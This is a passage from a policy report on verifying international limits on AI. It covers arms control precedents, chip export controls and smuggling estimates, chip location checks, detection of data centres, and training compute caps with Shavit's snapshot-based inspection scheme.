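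Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. He had reason to, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if Saddam could have opened these sites without endangering himself. That goes further than their evidence, because an American government determined to remove him might have found another reason for war.

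The INF Treaty shows that better tools can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Limited inspections and the scanner at Votkinsk gave each side enough information without exposing everything else.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, relate the difficulty of checking arms control limits to two properties of the technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn. They rated 24 weapons technologies on both and compared the ratings with what negotiators achieved.

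| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from 1970: SALT, then START | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits checked by spying or by restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". The only treaty they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification measures. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify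 and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

The two papers explain the success of SALT differently, though Vaynman worked on both. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962 but could not tell the space programme from the military one, because they shared rockets and launch pads. By the 1970s the missiles had moved into silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Both changes probably helped. For AI, the first explanation suggests better sensors, and the second suggests requiring developers to keep restricted work in facilities that look different from the rest.

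The ratings are only "high" or "low", and the researchers assigned them knowing how the negotiations had ended. The pattern is still useful because it explains why states accepted inspectors in nuclear plants but not around satellites.

### Chips as launchers, algorithms as germs

Large data centres, like missile silos, are expensive, slow to build and visible from above, and there are few of them at the frontier. States could check a cap on the number of very large sites much as they checked the SALT limits. Individual chips are easier to hide, so limits on who may hold them also depend on sales records and customs controls.

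Algorithms are more like biology, because a new training method leaves little physical trace and serves peaceful purposes as well as dangerous ones. The Soviet case suggests that outsiders would learn of forbidden research mainly from defectors, perhaps years late. Coe and Vaynman's model is too optimistic for algorithms because it assumes that enough access can make detection certain. That assumption fails if the method exists only in a researcher's head.

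The computations in a data centre fall between these cases. A silo has one purpose. A data centre is more like an enrichment plant, where outsiders can see that the machines are running but not what they are making. States let inspectors into enrichment plants because the plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy. AI is not, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone. They recommend rules on behaviour, such as what a state does with its AI systems, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

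Their verdict mainly concerns AI software inside military systems. They excluded components such as microprocessors, and means of production in general, from the 24 technologies, so their results have little bearing on limits on chips or training. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres. They advise governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make inspections less threatening.

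Another option is to limit civilian and military uses alike. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban easily because they would not have had to tell army trucks from delivery vans, but the ban would have crippled the economy. A cap on all large AI data centres would be a milder version of this. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing, but the cap would also hold back drug research and commercial software.

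Enforcing a narrower rule requires the equivalent of the Votkinsk scanner, a device that checks one fact and reveals nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe candidates, including meters that compare a site's power use with the work it has declared and taps on the cables between chips, but neither is ready yet.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI treaty would need its own significant quantity, which would keep shrinking, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little by comparison. If the treaty banned training runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the illustrative limit used earlier, an H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 4,000 years to reach the limit. The significant quantity would therefore be about 4,000 H100s running for a year. Chips five times as fast would reduce the number to 800, and better algorithms would reduce it further.

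Detecting violations in time is also harder. With 100,000 H100s, a cheat could finish a forbidden training run in about two weeks. Even monthly inspections, the shortest of the IAEA's usual intervals, could come too late, so monitoring would have to be continuous. Harack and colleagues think it could work even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread a run over many small sites with little loss.

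Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile, but nobody can show that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted, so a ban on possessing a model would be nearly impossible to verify. Limits on training a model, or on running it at scale, are more promising because both require chips.

Finally, armed forces owned the battleships and missiles, whereas companies lead in AI. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this should make inspection easier, since a commercial data centre usually holds fewer military secrets than a missile base. That advantage will shrink if armed forces move their own work into the same buildings. But companies have trade secrets to protect, which is why the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The countries with nuclear weapons eased the same worry in nuclear negotiations by volunteering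 their own civilian plants for inspection, so that other countries' industries would not be at a disadvantage. The United States could similarly volunteer its AI companies for inspection.

### What the record implies for AI treaties

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth surveyed past attempts to restrict weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They found that success depended on how desirable a limit was and how feasible it was to maintain. They judged desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. They concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may be possible. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which draws partly on Scharre's earlier work, also expects broad bans to fail because AI has so many applications. It adds that states mostly enforce arms control by reciprocity,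 meaning that if one breaks the rule, the others do too. This arrangement becomes less stable as more actors gain access to the technology.

A more recent position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), describes arms control as a proven way to reduce catastrophic risk and argues that AI researchers should help negotiate it. However, it states that agreements on military AI may add little security without credible verification.

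Baker's 2023 study is the most encouraging, though it covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, checked by mechanisms built into those chips. It finds that nuclear negotiators overcame problems at least as hard as the ones such checks would face. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, a bigger concession than disclosing a data centre's address. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA spent around $150 million on verification in 2022, a small sum for the AI industry.

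The optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and code on them, and on governments setting up a limited system early so that they can expand it when they need to. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, but slowly. The IAEA began applying full safeguards in the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol, which let it search for secret sites, came into use only in the late 1990s, after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

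## Limits on who may hold AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so chip controls have a longer enforcement record than any other limit on frontier AI. Smugglers have gotten hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls. China nevertheless has far less computing power than the United States, and its own factories cannot yet make enough chips to close the gap.

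### Four forms of the rule

An export ban forbids companies from sending certain chips, or the machines that make them, to particular countries or customers without a licence. Everyone else can buy as many as they like.

The strictest cap on chip production would be a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They argue that chip factories are so large, costly and fragile that rival states could easily check that production had stopped. But some of the same factories make processors for phones and laptops, so a cap that spared those products would require inspectors inside the factories to check which designs were being made.

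A registry tracks chips without restricting who can buy them. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number, buyer and location, and the owner reports every move or resale. An inspector who visits a data centre then knows which chips should be there.

Consolidation goes further by requiring owners to keep their chips at a small number of declared sites, where inspectors or cameras monitor them. Holding a large number of chips anywhere else would itself be a breach. This makes the rule much easier to apply, because an inspector who finds 5,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse doesn't have to work out how they were being used.

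*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry, two a production cap and only one consolidation. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or verifiably shutting down factories. They expect consolidation to take significant effort, and in 2025 they gave location tracking built into chips their lowest rating for readiness.

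### Few firms can make the chips

All four rules depend on the small number of companies able to make an AI chip. ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. TSMC, which has a near-monopoly on fabrication, uses these machines to make the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Memory and packaging are also bottlenecks.

Each logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to receive data fast enough to be useful. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it, though China's CXMT has started production. A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory side by side on another piece of silicon, with thousands of tiny wires between them. TSMC dominates this step too.

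Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too big and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. For a production cap, it may be better to count output at memory and packaging plants than at logic factories, because a larger share of advanced memory and packaging goes into AI chips.

Having few suppliers helps only if they know who their customers are. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Huawei had been under American export restrictions since 2019.

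### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export chips to China if their performance exceeded certain limits. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell below the limits. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls, told Congress that sales to China still exceeded $9 billion over the following year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, tightened them in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

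Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, before the US government began requiring licences for those too in April 2025. The US relaxed that restriction in July, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases, and it later restricted H20 imports itself.

Other rules also changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 a BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse certain exports to China with a case-by-case review. Nvidia could then sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. It has since stopped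 those sales, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Much of China's American hardware therefore arrived with the US government's permission. Those sales show what the government chose to allow, but not whether it could enforce a limit.

### How many chips smugglers moved

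The most detailed public study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached its estimate by two methods. One tracks chips as they leave the legitimate supply chain. The researchers compiled allegations from indictments and press investigations, which totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this figure for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25 per cent of diverted compute had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

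The other method starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers are willing to talk to journalists. Epoch AI estimated that between 38 and 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that each sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use dealers.

The supply-chain method gave a central estimate of 530,000 smuggled chips, and the dealer method gave 700,000. The similar results lend each other some support, but both methods use several of the same cases and news reports, so they could share errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators confirm. For example, if they have confirmed 150,000, the true total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

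Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own checks found only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia and Megaspeed have denied wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the other 50,000 or so went to China.

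CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Comparing customs records is an easy way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Legitimate differences in bookkeeping might explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

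Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips over about six months, as part of larger contracts that went through obscure intermediaries. These amounts are tiny compared with the billions in the customs records, so anyone relying on public documents to prove particular breaches will miss nearly all of them.

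### Catching the smugglers

A typical smuggler sets up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The company has disappeared by the time anyone asks about the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

American prosecutors have started to bring large cases. In November 2025 they indicted three Chinese nationals over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 they charged three people in the Supermicro case, including a co-founder of the company, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

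Large profits make chip smuggling difficult to deter. Epoch AI lists one case in which chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million. If the smuggler keeps the $53 million difference and has a 25 per cent chance of being punished, then by the arithmetic used earlier, the penalty would have to cost the smuggler more than $212 million to deter the sale. The real chance of punishment is probably lower, because Epoch AI's figure covers any diversion that comes to light, including cases that never reach a court. Prison is a serious threat to an American executive, but a much weaker one to a dealer in Shenzhen who is breaking no Chinese law.

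BIS also has few resources for enforcement. CNAS found that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave it much more work. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, and would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House had not yet voted on the bill when Mangalorean published *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The scheme looks like good value, since smuggling on this scale requires drivers, warehouse staff and accountants who could report it, and the fines would pay for the rewards.

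Nvidia is better placed than BIS to notice missing chips, but it also profits from selling them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was no evidence of diversion. The company later said that it had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Such sampling proves little unless inspectors also compare their counts with sales records, because looking at the chips in a building does not show whether others have been removed.

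Huang was more cautious under oath in December 2026. A lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said he acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. That may be true, but the controls depend heavily on what a seller knows, which gives sellers a reason not to find out whether their customers would divert chips.

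### Chips that China rents or makes

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use the best American chips by renting them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought Nvidia hardware and sold computing time to Chinese customers over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware or software.

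The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them this way. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, unless the customer is American. Exporters must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

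Stopping a Chinese-owned company from renting chips is harder than stopping a shipment. The chips stay where they are allowed to be, and the breach is a contract with a customer whose Chinese parent may be hidden behind several other companies. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a customer might rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators without any of them seeing the total.

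There may also be a legal weakness. BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way had been unlawful since 2023, a position that surprised the industry, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Yet BIS had previously urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, and a data centre operator in court would probably cite this as evidence that BIS lacked that power.

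The United States has a useful ally in Malaysia, whose trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A host country can inspect buildings and read electricity meters, which American officials cannot do abroad without permission.

China's other alternative to smuggling is to make its own chips, but its production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output in H100-equivalents would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Much of Huawei's output still relies on HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with only Chinese HBM its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable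 HBM as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

The controls on chipmaking machines have held up better than those on the chips. Without advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC is unlikely to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, while TSMC is moving towards 1.4 nanometres. Unlike a chip, an advanced lithography machine is enormous, comes only from ASML and needs regular servicing by ASML's engineers, so smuggling one would not be enough to keep it running. The controls on memory fall between the two in effectiveness, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argues that significant gaps in them are helping China to catch up.

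ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. By Epoch AI's count, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Nobody knows how much of that gap the controls caused, because American companies also spent far more and the Chinese government turned some chips away.

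The smuggling figures are a discouraging precedent for the kind of agreement researchers propose, though perhaps less so than they appear, because the United States imposes its controls on China against China's will. If China joined a treaty limiting chips, the Shenzhen dealers would be breaking Chinese law, and Chinese police could close them down. The danger would then be that the Chinese or American state itself decided to cheat, and the last four years don't show how well a treaty would withstand that. They do show that a rule against holding a few thousand chips will be widely evaded when the regulator is short of money and the chips are worth twice their list price across a border.

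### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to catch a chip that has moved. Modern Nvidia chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which they can use to prove their identity, and the most popular scheme combines this with a stopwatch:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back at once.
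3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmark servers do the same, and together the results narrow down where the chip could be.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a request and gets a signed reply *t* milliseconds later, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. For example, suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur checks a chip that is meant to be there. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away.

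Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, since the network may just be busy. It is also hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, a distance that accounts for only one millisecond of delay, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that.

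The scheme fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, an attacker could then fake the chip's location. For example, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply correctly while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. When it stops replying, the authorities know that something is wrong but not where the chip is, and someone has to go to Malaysia to investigate. The scheme also doesn't help with remote access, because a rented chip is still where its owner says it is.

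Engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s for security purposes. Barnett and colleagues gave the technology a low rating, but they were rating a system that could survive attack by a determined state, which is much harder to achieve than a demonstration with a cooperative owner. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors need access to the building, whereas timing a chip's reply reveals only its general location.

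The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into American law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a mild version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version would not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, would accept some existing business practices as security measures, and would let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. Manufacturers would still have to report credible information about diverted chips.

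By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, though neither chamber had passed the final text. Eastland reports that the Act is set to direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Two related bills are going into the defence bill too. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

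The duty to report may matter more than the tracking. A comparison of imports with an inventory revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors, a check that can be done in a spreadsheet without new security chips.

An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia then announced, on 30 November, that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where each processor is. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but the doubt about testing remains fair, because software running on a customer's machines has to withstand a customer who wants to defeat it.

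China objects to chip tracking on espionage grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding any would help hackers. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, but a Chinese buyer has no easy way to confirm that an American chip lacks one. This hardly matters for export controls, which don't require China's consent, but a treaty that tracked chips inside China would need hardware and servers that both governments had examined.

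### Chips already in the world

Tracking new chips doesn't cover those that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI could trace to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

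The estimate of that remainder is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the quantity inspectors would be looking for. The illustrative forbidden run used earlier would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year, so a million H100s could complete about 250 such runs in that time.

A government may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. A government with access to sales records could locate more, but some owners will not want to be found, and inspectors would then have to search for the buildings that house their chips.

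What gives a data centre away is heat. Practically all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the equipment that removes it sits outside or on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this changes as a site shrinks:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling visible from outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of that size |
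| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

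Electricity records have the same weakness. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, a manageable number to check, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar electricity use. To find a 100-kilowatt data centre, an inspector would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation to read the meters, and a cheating government would not allow it.

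Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable and that smaller ones increasingly are not. The figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so the true limit could well be lower.

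All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. A state could put its chips inside an existing factory or underground, and generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 10,000 could finish the illustrative forbidden run in about five months.

The limit will also get worse as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment rather than computing power. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips perform 5.4 times as much computation per megawatt as the previous generation. Even if that generation were no more efficient than the H100, a 10-megawatt building full of Rubin chips would have the computing power of 54,000 H100s.

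Enforcing several proposals would mean finding much smaller sites than this. Koopmanschap and Barten list the amount of computing power at which each proposal would require a site to be licensed or monitored. In H100 equivalents, one threshold is about 1,000 chips, another is about 100, and the strictest is 16. Satellites will not find 16 chips, so enforcing a threshold that low depends on owners' declarations, sales records and informants.

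This is why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. If every new chip is registered as it leaves the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. They would still have to check what the declared chips were computing and watch for theft, which would be the only way the hidden stock could grow.

Registering new chips is a more attractive approach because production is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and Nvidia alone is on course to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten counted in total. A registry that had opened in January 2026 would already cover about half of the world's AI computing power. For each year that governments wait, they would have another year's production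 of unregistered chips to find.

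## Limits on the size of training runs

A training compute cap forbids training a model with more than a set number of operations. Inspectors could use a chip registry to find out where the computing power is, but to enforce a cap they also need to know how the chips have been used. No government can yet check that reliably inside a rival's data centres. Researchers made quick progress on these checks in 2026, though mostly on single chips and in simulations. Every check also gets harder as the cap gets lower.

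### Counting the operations

The usual estimate, C ≈ 6ND, needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the run took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had exceeded a limit of 10²⁵. A cap therefore has to specify which parameters count.

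An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can estimate the size of a training run from the hardware. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the software achieves) should give roughly the amount of computation the developer declared. If the chips could have done far more than the declared run needed, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

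A cap also has to specify what counts as a single run. DeepSeek trained V3's base model further with reinforcement learning to make R1, which reasons at length before it answers. If only the first stage counted, a developer could stop just below the limit and then continue training the same model as a separate run. California's law on frontier AI prevents this by counting later training toward the original run's total.

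### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither limits the size of training runs. A US executive order issued in October 2023 also used a compute threshold, requiring developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Treaty proposals go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found compute thresholds in four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the strictest thresholds, in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025)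 and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Law or proposal | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework |
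| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer needs a licence |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their limit would have outlawed the training of R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. People could still use existing models. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit a run eleven times the size of the trillion-parameter example used earlier.

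### Proving how a model was trained

A regulator can demand a domestic developer's training logs. For a rival state, the most detailed plan is still the one that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. It relies on the fact that a chip taking part in training holds some of the model's parameters in its memory, and that their exact values depend on everything the developer has done in the run so far. It would work like this:

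1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the parameters in memory and records its hash, a short code that in practice no other file would produce.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
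4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that led to it.
5. In a small data centre that both sides trust, a program repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each one leads from one saved copy of the model to the next. The match is only approximate, because chips introduce small random errors.
6. If the transcript holds up, the program adds up the run's compute and tells the inspectors whether it was within the cap. They never see the data or the model.

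Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, just as the IAEA does not measure every container. If a randomly chosen chip has a chance *q* of holding evidence, the number of chips they need for a probability *p* of catching the run is

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly spends 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. The run needs about 3,900 chips, even at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will have saved at least one, so *q*, the share of all the company's chips that hold a snapshot from the run, is about 3.7 per cent. Inspecting 62 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the company. Shavit calculates that for a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP), OpenAI's leading model in 2020, inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 of the 100,000 chips every year.

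Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could catch training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. That assumed a global stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s. The number of inspectors needed is proportional to the world's computing power and inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require more than 2,000, and that number would double each time the stock doubled.

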